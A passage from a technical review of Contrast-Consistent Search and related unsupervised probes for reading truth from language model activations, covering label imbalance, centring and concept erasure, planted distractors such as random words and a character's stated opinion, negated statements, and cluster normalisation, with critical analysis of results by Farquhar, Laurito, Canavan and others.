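| 1 | 0 | no such questions | 0 |

At q = 0.9, the signs are still right, but truth has become much less salient. A distractor that splits the questions evenly keeps its average size of 1. If it was as salient as truth before centring, it is now about 2.8 times as salient by this measure. (The same formula applies to distractors, so one that splits the questions 90 to 10 becomes weaker too.)

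The dividing line is also in the wrong place. Suppose the probe has found the truth coordinate, and its values contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With balanced answers, the induced classifier would be about 98% accurate. At q = 0.9, the "Yes" questions are only 0.2 from the dividing line, so the classifier gets about a third of them wrong, and its overall accuracy is 69%. The bias b can't correct this because it doesn't affect which side of 0.5 the averaged answer falls on.

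At q = 1, every text ending in "Yes" is true and every text ending in "No" is false, so truth and the answer word are the same feature and centring removes both.

The 2022 experiments don't test any of this, since Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in every dataset. In a real application without labels, nobody would know q. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for malicious code when almost all the available code is harmless.

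They tested imbalance by training probes on solutions to school maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B, varying the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%. As expected, training on only correct solutions made both CCS and the top principal component significantly worse than training on a balanced set. But training on only incorrect solutions worked about as well as training on the balanced set, or better. This difference doesn't follow from the formula, which gives an average size of zero whether the solutions are all correct or all incorrect.

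One possible explanation is that real models don't represent truth with only two values. If some errors are easier for the model to detect than others, the truth coordinate will vary among incorrect solutions, and subtracting the mean leaves that variation in place. Correct solutions may vary less. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by measuring the variance along a labelled truth direction in each set. The misplaced dividing line wouldn't show up in these results because Canavan and colleagues measured AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the test items.

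Their second test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method got an AUROC above 0.75. With the 8B model, CCS could reach 0.75 on a balanced training set. They suggest estimating the labels with a weak classifier, such as the model's own zero-shot answers, and resampling the data to make it more balanced. They add that this could fail if the weak classifier tracks a salient distractor instead of truth.

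### Scaling, prompts and the missing ablation

To rescale each half, Burns and colleagues divide it by the average length of its vectors, though they say many other scales are probably reasonable. Rescaling doesn't affect the proof, because a mean of zero stays zero when divided by a constant. Dividing each half by a single number also doesn't change the relative salience of directions within that half.

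Laurito and colleagues instead describe the method as dividing by a standard deviation. The post *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* does too, and specifies a separate standard deviation for each entry of the vector. Dividing each entry by its own standard deviation can change which directions have the most variance, and so which feature CCS prefers. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* says that the original code normalised the lengths of the vectors, not the individual entries. It also says that the public repository left out variance normalisation by default, and that this "matters a lot" with even slight regularisation. That makes sense because weight decay penalises larger weights, and the probe needs weights twice as large to produce the same outputs from activations half as large.

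Normalising each prompt wording separately seems more important. When Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all the wordings for a dataset, they computed separate means for each wording. Some wordings end in "positive" or "negative" and others in "choice 1" or "choice 2", so the average difference between x+ and x- depends on the wording. Pooled means would leave part of that difference in the data. A probe could then answer "Yes" to everything under one wording and "No" to everything under another, and still have a low loss. Separate means make this impossible for a linear probe, by the same proof as before.

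The 2022 paper doesn't compare CCS with and without centring. Running CRC-TPC without centring wouldn't replace that comparison, because PCA normally subtracts the mean of the differences. Centring the two halves first therefore doesn't change the top component, only where zero lies along that component. The case for centring in CCS rests mainly on the argument about the answer word.

### Concept erasure

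EleutherAI used a different normalisation in its 2023 follow-up to CCS. It applied LEACE (Belrose et al.) to erase linear information about which half of the pair an activation came from. It also erased information about which paraphrase of the statement the text used.

LEACE rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction, removes the direction that correlates with the unwanted class, and then undoes the rescaling. Of the linear maps (with a constant shift) that make the class means equal, this one changes the vectors the least on average. Unlike centring, it applies the same map to every vector, so it doesn't need to know the class of a new vector. For CCS this isn't much of an advantage, because we always know which answer we appended.

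The map can remove more than centring does. Write P for its linear part. To make the two means equal, P has to send μ+ − μ- to zero, so for any pair

P[φ(x+) − φ(x-)] = P[h(x+) − h(x-)]

The erased difference is therefore the centred difference with one more direction removed. For example, if the model represents "Yes" and "No" more strongly when the last word is "banana", centring leaves a distractor along the answer-word direction, but erasure can remove it.

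With a small training set, though, this extra removal usually doesn't happen. If there are fewer texts than entries in each vector, some linear function normally identifies the appended answer exactly for every training text. LEACE without regularisation then subtracts exactly the difference between the class means, which is the same as centring except for a shift common to all the texts. This would apply to 600 pairs of GPT-J activations, because they come from 1,200 texts and each vector has 4,096 entries. Any difference between the two methods would appear only on new texts.

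Erasure doesn't solve the distractor problem either. In the balanced toy model, it removes a and leaves a·w and a·y unchanged, just as centring does. With paraphrases, erasing the paraphrase and the answer word as two separate classes also leaves their interaction in place. Treating each combination as its own class would remove it.

EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. The reported comparisons varied the weights of the terms in the new objective and the style of the prompts. They didn't vary the erasure step, so they don't show whether erasure improved the probes.

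## Which features do trained probes actually find?

Trained probes mostly find whichever feature separates the two halves of each contrast pair most strongly. When Farquhar and colleagues planted a distractor in the prompts, CCS often learned the distractor instead of the right answer, and so did methods without the CCS loss. Other researchers have reproduced this for crude distractors, but the results for subtle ones are mixed.

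The experiments used the models Chinchilla, T5-11B (also used in the 2022 experiments) and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The main datasets were IMDb, BoolQ and DBpedia. The DBpedia task is to pick the topic of a short text from two options. Each experiment compared a default prompt with a modified one, with 50 CCS probes trained on each prompt from different random starts.

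In the first two experiments, Farquhar and colleagues planted the distractor in questions at random. They measured how often a probe agreed with the right answer (truth accuracy) and with the distractor (distractor accuracy). Because the assignment was random, a probe that follows the distractor perfectly has a truth accuracy of about 50%.

They used one prompt wording per dataset, whereas Burns and colleagues used about nine. This probably matters little, because a separate comparison of one wording with several showed no major difference.

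### Random words

The first experiment is the one Sam Marks asked about, in which every text ends in "Banana" or "Shed".

On IMDb with Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods had high truth accuracy with the default prompt and about 50% with the modified one. With the modified prompt, PCA (the CRC-TPC method) and k-means sorted the reviews by their last word instead. A substantial number of the 50 CCS probes identified the last word with 100% accuracy, while others did not find it.

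Those other probes apparently didn't find the sentiment either, because truth accuracy was at chance. The toy model with only two features doesn't predict this, since its probes always end up with one or the other. Comparing the two accuracies for some idealised probes helps to narrow down what happened:

| What the probe follows | Truth accuracy | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The sentiment | 100% | 50% |
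| The last word | 50% | 100% |
| An equal mixture of the two | 75% | 75% |
| The sentiment for "Banana", its opposite for "Shed" | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing relevant | 50% | 50% |

The fourth probe is the XOR of truth with the last word. It has a low CCS loss if the model represents that XOR, and on both measures it looks like a probe that has learned nothing. Truth accuracy computed separately for the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews would distinguish the two probes, but Farquhar and colleagues don't report it.

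The design makes the distractor about as prominent as possible, because CCS reads the activations of the last token, which here belongs to the distractor word. The experiment achieves its purpose of showing that CCS can learn an irrelevant feature, but it's a poor guide to how often this would happen with ordinary prompts.

Results varied more across the other datasets and models. On BoolQ, Chinchilla showed roughly the same pattern, although truth accuracy wasn't high even with the default prompt. On DBpedia, the top principal component of the pair differences followed the right answer and the second followed the last word, so PCA and k-means did well on truth. CCS found the right answer from some starting points and the word from others. This supports the salience explanation better than another failure would have, because the methods recovered truth where it was the more prominent feature.

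T5-11B behaved like Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. On DBpedia, all its unsupervised results were near chance, even though logistic regression could solve the task. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the model encodes the answer linearly but not saliently enough. They may be right, but they report logistic regression's accuracy on its training data, which can be high without a real signal if there are few questions relative to the number of activations.

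T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the random words. Its CCS probes still learned the word from some starting points.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on IMDb with other pairs of random words and with Mistral-7B, training on 70% of the data and testing on the rest. With whole-dataset normalisation, average truth accuracy was 53% for CCS and 51% for CRC-TPC, against 94% for logistic regression. Because the logistic regression was tested on held-out data, its accuracy is good evidence that the sentiment was still readable from the activations. Results were similar for five other models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the random-word result is not specific to Chinchilla or T5.

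### Alice's stated opinion

A real dataset is unlikely to contain random words at the end of its questions, so the second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt begins with a description of Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies. After the review comes a sentence giving Alice's opinion of it, which is randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The prompt ends with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

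With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did poorly on the actual sentiment. This time the CCS probes didn't split into two groups, so choosing the one with the lowest loss probably wouldn't have helped. In a plot of the top principal components, the pairs formed two large groups by Alice's opinion, each containing smaller groups by sentiment. The same problem appeared at every layer of Chinchilla that Farquhar and colleagues tested.

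One statement of Alice's opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more repetition, so its main results use five statements of the same opinion. Even then, its CCS probes split between the two features more often than the other models' probes did. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust.

It is tempting to conclude that the probes had found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a simpler explanation fits equally well. The prompt contains the word "positive" or "negative" once for Alice's view and once for the appended answer, and the probe may only detect whether the two words match:

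| Alice's view | Appended answer | Answer agrees with Alice | Words match |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes | yes |
| positive | negative | no | no |
| negative | positive | no | no |
| negative | negative | yes | yes |

The last two columns are identical, so we cannot distinguish the two explanations by measuring accuracy on this dataset. Under either explanation, the probe has found an XOR of the appended answer with a property of the question, as it did with the random words. If the word-matching explanation is correct, we learn nothing about simulated beliefs from this result.

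An experiment by Canavan and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a school maths question with two proposed solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The prompt also said that a professor had given a numerical answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. They formed the contrast pair by appending "True" and "False" to the claim that the first solution was more correct, so the professor's opinion never contained the answer word.

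Most methods still lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Matching text could still contribute, because the professor's number also appears in one of the solutions, but a probe would have to detect more than a match between two answer words.

Another difficulty is that the Alice prompt says everybody always copies Alice, so the most natural continuation of "I think it is" is arguably Alice's answer. A probe could then follow Alice because it tracks which continuation is likely. Laurito and colleagues' results suggest that this effect isn't strong in smaller models. They asked six models for their own answers with and without Alice's opinion, and the opinion made little difference to accuracy for most of them. However, two of the six were near chance in both cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

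Alice's opinion also affected Laurito and colleagues' probes less than Farquhar and colleagues' probes. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, but most of the rest had truth accuracy near chance. The average was 56%, compared with 68% for CRC-TPC and 85% for logistic regression. Alice's opinion seems to have disrupted CCS without becoming the feature it learned in place of truth. In the other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, but less than in the original experiments.

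### Alice's implied opinion

In the third experiment, the prompt shows three worked examples in which Alice chooses the topic of a text from DBpedia, but it never states her opinion on the question being tested. In the default version, Alice always answers correctly. In the modified version, Alice deliberately gives the wrong topic whenever the text is about a company, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist. A fourth text follows, and Alice chooses the first option in one half of the contrast pair and the second option in the other.

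Half of the texts were about companies. A probe that follows Alice's opinion is right about all the other texts and wrong about all the company texts, so its overall accuracy is 50% whichever of its two outputs is taken to mean "true". Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the non-company texts to choose that output for each probe, and measured accuracy on the company texts separately.

With the modified prompt, almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies. The same probes did well on other topics, so their errors on companies weren't a general failure. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right topic.

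In the toy model, training finds a distractor from half of the starting points when the distractor is as salient as truth. A share of almost half would mean that the two features were about equally salient, with truth slightly ahead, which would also explain why PCA found truth. If so, keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, might often have selected a probe for the right topic. Farquhar and colleagues report the full spread of probes but don't say which had the lowest loss.

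The probes that followed Alice also weren't obviously wrong. The completed text reads 'Alice says "Choice 1"', and given what the prompt says about Alice, that sentence is true when it gives the wrong topic. A probe that tracked the literal truth of the text would therefore follow Alice. This doesn't help someone who wants to know the topic and can't tell which of the two features a probe has learned. But it makes the experiment weaker evidence that CCS is biased toward something other than truth, and better evidence that "truth" is ambiguous in a prompt about what a character says.

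The result did not extend to the other models. T5-FLAN-XXL had high accuracy on every kind of text with both prompts. T5-11B's CCS probes got only about 60% of the non-company texts right but did much better on companies, again with both prompts. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the probes mostly detect whether the topic is a company and can't tell the other thirteen topics apart. If that's correct, T5-11B's probes learned a spurious feature that came from the mix of topics in the dataset and didn't depend on Alice's opinion.

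Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the result on three models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes had high accuracy in all settings, a few were near chance, and none matched Alice's answers on company texts. CRC-TPC classified every company text correctly. Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the difference, because Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's bias more clearly.

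In this failed replication, the biased prompt reduced the models' own accuracy on companies from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B, from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 39% for Phi-2. Mistral-7B's output was therefore usually wrong about companies, while most CCS probes still gave the right topic. CCS was invented to recover correct answers when a model's output is wrong, and this is probably the most favourable result for the method in any of the planted-distractor experiments. CRC-TPC did the same without the CCS loss, so the result isn't evidence for that loss in particular.

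Farquhar and colleagues also tried to recover mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but most of the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The evidence that CCS finds the beliefs of simulated characters therefore consists of one experiment in which matching words would explain the result, and one that worked on only one model.

### Small changes in the prompt

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked whether a given answer was true or false. They did not deliberately add a distracting feature to the prompts, as they had in the earlier experiments. One version of the prompt had no introduction, another began by instructing a "Professor Smith" to interpret each question literally and not to fall for myths, and a third kept the instructions but left out the professor.

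With Chinchilla, both sets of instructions improved truth accuracy over the plain prompt, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic with T5-FLAN-XXL, and T5-11B was mostly at chance regardless of the wording.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that these irrelevant details wouldn't matter if the methods detected knowledge. One could object that the details are relevant, because CCS assumes that the model evaluates the truth of a text while processing it, and an instruction to be careful might make it do so. In that case, the better prompt would improve the information in the activations, and a probe trained on labels should also improve.

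Laurito and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that allows this comparison. They preferred a different dataset, CommonClaim, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. (Their results on TruthfulQA itself varied too much for any conclusion.) For Mistral-7B, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Plain prompt | Instructions only | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 81% | 81% |
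| CRC-TPC | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

The labelled probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the instructions changed how easily an unsupervised method could find truth without noticeably changing how well a linear probe could detect it. This is what we would expect if the instructions made truth more salient, and it counts against the objection, at least for this model and dataset.

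It also creates a practical problem. Without labels, nobody could have known that the plain prompt was the worst of the three.

### Why PCA and k-means find the same distractors

PCA and k-means don't use the CCS loss, so their failures can't be due to a flaw in it. They fail because, like CCS, they find whatever varies most in the pair differences.

In the toy model, the banana/shed feature has scale s and truth has scale t. After centring, the difference between the two halves of a pair is ±2s along the first direction and ±2t along the second. The variances are 4s² and 4t², so the first principal component is the banana/shed direction whenever s is larger than t. The differences lie at the four corners of a rectangle with sides 4s and 4t. Dividing the longer side into two groups leaves the points closest to their group's centre, so the best two-cluster k-means solution also separates the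 questions by the more salient feature.

The result of CCS depends more on the starting point than the results of PCA and k-means do. This matches the experiments, in which PCA and k-means usually settled on one feature, while CCS often split between two.

Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Emmons, who noticed that CRC-TPC reached roughly 97–98% of CCS's accuracy in the 2022 experiments. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs, not the new loss, account for most of the method's performance. The percentage makes the two methods look slightly closer than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. On the averages Emmons used, CRC-TPC's improvement over guessing is about 91% of CCS's, so his conclusion still holds. With default prompts, Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and k-means performed as well as CCS or better across Chinchilla's layers, and varied less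 between runs.

They also checked how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. Two methods with accuracies p and q and unrelated errors should agree on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the questions. If both are 80% accurate, that is 68%. In every case, the actual agreement was higher than this formula predicts.

Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the consistency condition has little effect. The evidence is weak, because almost any two methods that use the same activations will make some of the same mistakes. For example, questions that the language model gets wrong are hard for both.

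The two methods also don't always fail together. When Alice stated her opinion, CRC-TPC was 12 points more accurate than CCS on Mistral-7B, and in the implied-opinion experiment on Chinchilla, only CCS tracked Alice's opinion. If anything, her opinion affected CCS more than CRC-TPC in these cases.

### Negated statements

A probe can also pick up a spurious feature that nobody planted, when that feature happens to coincide with truth in the training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) looked for this in LLaMA 30b by testing CCS and a supervised method by Azaria and Mitchell, which trains a small neural network on labelled statements. They concluded that both methods fail to generalise in very basic ways. According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth.

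The supervised probes illustrate what a basic failure looks like. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and tested them on other topics, and then on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, the accuracies were:

| Test statements | Original | Negated | Negated, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
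| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data also included the original versions of the test statements and labelled negations from the other topic. The probes were still not much better than chance. These accuracies are for labelled probes, not CCS probes.

The two directions described in *Truth is Universal* explain how a probe's accuracy can fall below 50%. A probe that relies mostly on whether a statement would be true without the "not" will get most negated statements wrong. In a dataset without negations, this feature always matches truth, so a probe can't be trained to separate the two, with labels or with the CCS loss.

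Adding negated statements to the training data should help a labelled probe more than it helps CCS, because the labels then show which feature is truth. But if the two halves of each pair differ only in an appended "Yes" or "No", the XOR of truth with negation is also perfectly consistent, so the CCS loss still doesn't favour truth over it.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue on conceptual grounds that, even if language models have beliefs, consistency isn't enough to identify them, because other features can be consistent in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues later proved a similar result about the CCS loss.

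Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute the empirical half of the case. They think the failure on negations comes mainly from the language model, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on labelled statements without negation and tested them on negated ones, for six topics. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently.

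But Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low threshold, and they didn't test CCS. A more consistent truth direction in the model would give CCS a better feature to find, but CCS could still find a more salient feature instead.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* applies CCS to negated statements in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The statements are harmful stereotypes and their safe counterparts, so a successful probe separates harmful from safe, which isn't the same as separating false from true. As a control, the word "not" was replaced with the meaningless string "ttt". This lowered the scores of models that had separated the two kinds of statement coherently, but not the scores of the others. A good score in the first group therefore depends at least partly on the negation itself, while in the second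 group the probe may respond to something else in the text.

### Newer models

Chinchilla dates from March 2022 and T5 from 2019, and the models used by Laurito and colleagues are from 2023 and 2024. All are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. The experiments with T5-FLAN-XXL suggest that instruction tuning makes distractors less of a problem. But the effect of Alice's implied opinion did not appear in smaller models, which suggests that size could make subtle distractors worse. Current models are larger and more heavily tuned. Testing the same distractors on one model family at several sizes, with and without instruction tuning, would separate the two effects.

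In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues came close to repeating the earlier experiments, although they used base versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. Besides the professor's opinion, they added two stylistic distractors to the maths solutions. Extra punctuation in one of the two solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They think the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more salient to the model. This explanation fits the earlier results, though they didn't measure salience separately. It also suggests that many irrelevant differences in a dataset are harmless.

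They then looked for competition between features that were already in the data. They asked either whether comments from a news site were toxic or whether they were sexually explicit. Even when the prompt asked about explicitness, CCS's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Most of the other methods did the same, including some that prompt the model without using a probe. So part of the problem may be what the model attends to, which changing the probe loss can't fix.

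In another test, Canavan and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no right answer. They hoped for confident scores on the maths and intermediate ones on the politics. Instead, CCS separated the maths items from the political ones, so the spurious feature was which dataset an item came from. They admit that such a mixture is unrealistic, but the test shows CCS finding a distractor that nobody had planted, in a model the size of Chinchilla.

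*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) used a more recent model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B from 2025. The long conversations before the test questions have an effect similar to that of a planted distractor, although the study contains none. In one conversation, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it makes spiritual claims about chakras. After either one, Gemma answered 95% of the general factual questions correctly, compared with 99% without a conversation, but the CCS probes often classified the same questions worse than chance.

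The labelled probes in that study were trained on the same generic questions and could still largely separate true from false answers to them, so the information was still present in a form that a linear probe could use. CCS had found directions that matched truth in short prompts but diverged from it in longer ones, and its high accuracy on the short prompts did not indicate this.

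## Does cluster normalisation remove the spurious solutions?

Cluster normalisation removes some spurious solutions, but only when the distractor is visible in the average of a pair's two activations. It raised CCS accuracy on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% when the distractor was random words, but made no appreciable difference in a later test where the distractor was a professor's opinion.

Laurito and colleagues designed cluster normalisation for distractors that whole-dataset normalisation does not remove. In the toy model, centring the banana and shed questions separately would remove a·w, but that requires knowing that the last word is the distractor. Cluster normalisation is meant to find the groups without that knowledge.

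### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the last-token activations φ(x+) and φ(x-) of every pair at one layer.
2. Average the two activations of each pair: m = ½[φ(x+) + φ(x-)].
3. Sort the averages into clusters.
4. Inside each cluster c, subtract the mean of that cluster's x+ activations from each x+ and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for x-.
5. Train one CCS or CRC-TPC probe on the normalised pairs from all the clusters together.

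For Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues used layer 24, three quarters of the way through the network. For step 3 they used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points separated by sparse regions, with Euclidean distance and a minimum cluster size of five pairs. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance, which is useful when the distractors are unknown.

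HDBSCAN also leaves isolated points without a cluster, and the paper doesn't explain how to normalise those pairs. If they all go into one leftover group, they get something close to whole-dataset normalisation.

Laurito and colleagues used 70% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing, and fitted 50 probes in each experiment. They applied whole-dataset normalisation to the test pairs instead of cluster normalisation, because a new pair might come from a different dataset and not belong to any training cluster, and because they wanted the probe to find a feature of the unaltered activations. This also made their results comparable with those of the original method.

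### Why it clusters the averages

If step 3 sorted the differences φ(x+) − φ(x-) instead, it could easily remove truth. The differences contain a·y, so the clusters might separate the questions whose right answer is "Yes" from the others, and centring within each cluster would then remove that distinction.

Averaging is meant to hide truth from the clustering step. One half of each pair is true and the other is false, so the truth coordinate cancels, and so does the appended answer. A distractor that both halves share does not cancel. In the toy model, with balanced answers for both last words, this works perfectly:

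| Coordinate | Average of the pair | x+ after centring in clusters | x- after centring in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w | w | 0 | 0 |
| a·w | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a·y | 0 | y | −y |

Only w is left in the averages, so the pairs form a banana cluster and a shed cluster. In the banana cluster, a·w is 1 for every x+ and −1 for every x-, so subtracting the means reduces it to zero. The same happens in the shed cluster with the signs reversed. The only coordinate left for a probe to find is a·y, which still varies within each cluster because half of the right answers there are "Yes" and half are "No".

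### Results on Mistral-7B

Laurito and colleagues repeated the random-word and stated-opinion experiments on IMDb reviews. Average accuracies on the prompts with distractors, in per cent:

| Distractor | Method | Whole-dataset normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 51 | 81 | 94 |
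| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | CRC-TPC | 68 | 69 | 85 |

With random words, cluster normalisation closed about 59% of the gap to the labelled probe for CCS and 70% for CRC-TPC. Plots of the pair differences suggest that it did so for the intended reason. The top principal component separated the reviews by their last word under whole-dataset normalisation and by sentiment under cluster normalisation.

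The test pairs were normalised only over the whole dataset, so their activations still contained the distractor. The higher accuracy must therefore come from a better direction, not from cleaner test data.

The same design may also explain part of the remaining gap. A probe trained on cluster-normalised data isn't exposed to the distractor, so it doesn't learn to ignore the distractor's direction. For example, if the distractor is twice as salient as truth and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a probe that finds the truth direction exactly projects a test text x+ to y + 0.6w. This is 1.6 units from the dividing line when y and w have the same sign, but only 0.4 when they have opposite signs. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, accuracy falls from about 98% without the distractor to 89% with it. A labelled probe trained with the distractor present could tilt away from it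 and reach about 97%.

When asked directly, Mistral-7B was 86% accurate on the reviews without random words, better than either unsupervised probe with cluster normalisation. (The random word comes after the answer, so there was no sensible way to include it when asking the model.) With Alice's opinion in the prompt, the model's own answers were only 59% accurate, compared with 77% for CCS with cluster normalisation.

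The Alice results are harder to explain than the random-word results. CRC-TPC barely changed, presumably because Alice's opinion wasn't the top component. If it had been, CRC-TPC would have scored about 50% under whole-dataset normalisation instead of 68%. But CCS gained 21 points, which Laurito and colleagues attribute to the removal of her opinion. Only a few of the original CCS probes had followed Alice, so most probes can't have switched from her opinion to the sentiment. Perhaps her opinion had been mixing with other features and disrupting the training.

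Alternatively, normalising in smaller groups may help CCS for reasons unrelated to Alice, such as the separate rescaling of each cluster. Normalising the pairs in random groups of the same sizes as the clusters could test this, but the paper doesn't include that control.

### Other models

Laurito and colleagues also ran both experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B, using activations from four layers of each model. Cluster normalisation usually made the unsupervised probes more accurate in the random-word experiment, and it tended to help in the experiment with Alice's opinion too, but by less.

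In the Alice experiment, cluster normalisation also tended to help on the default prompts, which don't contain Alice's opinion. This may be because it removed natural distractors in the reviews. The result is also consistent with part of the gain having nothing to do with distractors.

Phi-2 was the exception, as its probes in the Alice experiment did worse with cluster normalisation than without it. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the other models, but their own figures don't support this well. When asked directly for the sentiment of the default reviews in the random-word experiment, Phi-2 was 84% accurate, while Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B were both at 51%. Direct answers are an imperfect measure of what a model represents, but if low capability were the cause, those two models should have had trouble before Phi-2 did.

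The implied-opinion experiment couldn't test cluster normalisation. Most of the probes were already accurate with whole-dataset normalisation, so there was no distraction to remove.

### What survives inside the clusters

Even with perfect clustering, normalisation leaves more than truth in the activations. In the decomposition of the pair differences, it removes the interaction between the last word and the appended answer but keeps y[T + J(w)], where J(w) is the interaction between the last word and truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that this term remains and describe the remaining features as related to knowledge, but a feature can be related to knowledge without giving the right answers.

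The clearest case of a spurious solution that survives cluster normalisation is the triple product a·y·w. It is 1 for true banana texts and false shed texts, and −1 for the others. Its average over each pair is zero, so the clustering step doesn't detect it. It equals a·y inside the banana cluster and −a·y inside the shed cluster, so centring keeps it for the same reason it keeps truth. A probe on this coordinate is right on every banana question and wrong on every shed question, so its accuracy is 50%.

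The loss doesn't favour truth over this feature. Any mixture of the two gives the halves of a pair exactly opposite projections, and the average loss has the same form as in the earlier case of truth and the last word. If the two features are equally salient, training therefore finds the triple product from half the starting points. CRC-TPC finds it whenever it is more salient than truth.

Something similar could happen with negation. Suppose half of the questions in a dataset contain "not". The word appears in both halves of a pair, so the clusters could easily separate negated questions from the rest. Normalisation would then leave the XOR of truth with negation in place, and in at least one small model this XOR is more salient than truth.

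The overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, but a few labelled questions from each cluster would.

Cluster normalisation doesn't affect Theorem 1 either. The theorem is about the probabilities a probe assigns to texts, and normalisation changes only the vectors the probe computes them from. Every labelling of the questions still has a rule with zero loss.

Cluster normalisation limits which labellings a linear probe can fit on the training set. The centred differences in each cluster sum to zero, so the probe can't label every question in a cluster "Yes" or every question "No". It can still fit any labelling that uses both answers in every cluster, if the activation vectors have enough dimensions.

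With 600 questions in two clusters of 300, cluster normalisation excludes almost none of the possible labellings. With 120 clusters of five, it leaves 30 of the 32 possible labellings for each cluster. About one in 2,300 of all labellings then remains, which is still roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁷.

Cluster normalisation may also rule out the correct labelling. If the right answers are random and balanced, a cluster of five has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only "Yes" or only "No" answers. Out of 120 clusters, seven or eight would be uniform on average, and a linear probe must get at least one training question wrong in each. Small clusters also shrink the truth coordinate in general. In random clusters of n questions, its average size before any rescaling is 1 − 1/n of its original value, or 80% for clusters of five. Splitting the data more finely therefore removes more distractors but also more of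 the truth signal.

### When the clusters follow the right answers

Cluster normalisation does worst when all the questions in each cluster have the same right answer, because centring each cluster then removes truth information along with the appended answer, just as centring the whole dataset does when every right answer is "Yes". Training only on incorrect maths solutions did little harm, which suggests that centring may remove less of the truth information in real models, but training only on correct solutions did hurt.

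Such clusters will form if the pair average contains the right answer in a salient form. This is quite plausible for film reviews, because the right answer is the sentiment of the review, and both halves of the pair contain the review. If the model represents that sentiment at the last token, separately from whether the appended answer matches it, the toy model needs another coordinate, y, which averaging leaves unchanged. If the averages then form clusters by y, cluster normalisation removes a·y.

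Cluster normalisation assumes that each cluster's average contains no information about the model's knowledge. Laurito and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, saying that it seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. Their results show that it did little harm on IMDb, since the probes would have lost the sentiment if the clusters had followed it closely. But the averages may still have contained some information about sentiment, if another feature, such as the last word, had more influence on the clusters.

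In Llama-2-7b, a different kind of contrast pair seems to violate the assumption. Schouten and Bloem took statements about which country a city is in, with and without "not", and found three orthogonal directions. One separates true statements from false ones, another separates statements by whether the version without "not" is true, and the third separates statements with "not" from those without it.

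If a pair consists of a statement and its negation, both halves have the same value on the second of these directions, and that value is the right answer to whether the city is in the country. Averaging the two halves therefore preserves it. Whether HDBSCAN would form clusters along this direction depends on what else varies in the averages.

One could test the assumption on any labelled dataset by training a probe on the labels to predict the right answer from the pair averages, and by counting the share of "Yes" answers in each cluster. An accurate probe alone wouldn't prove that the method fails, but clusters with very uneven shares would be a clear warning.

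### Distractors that averaging hides

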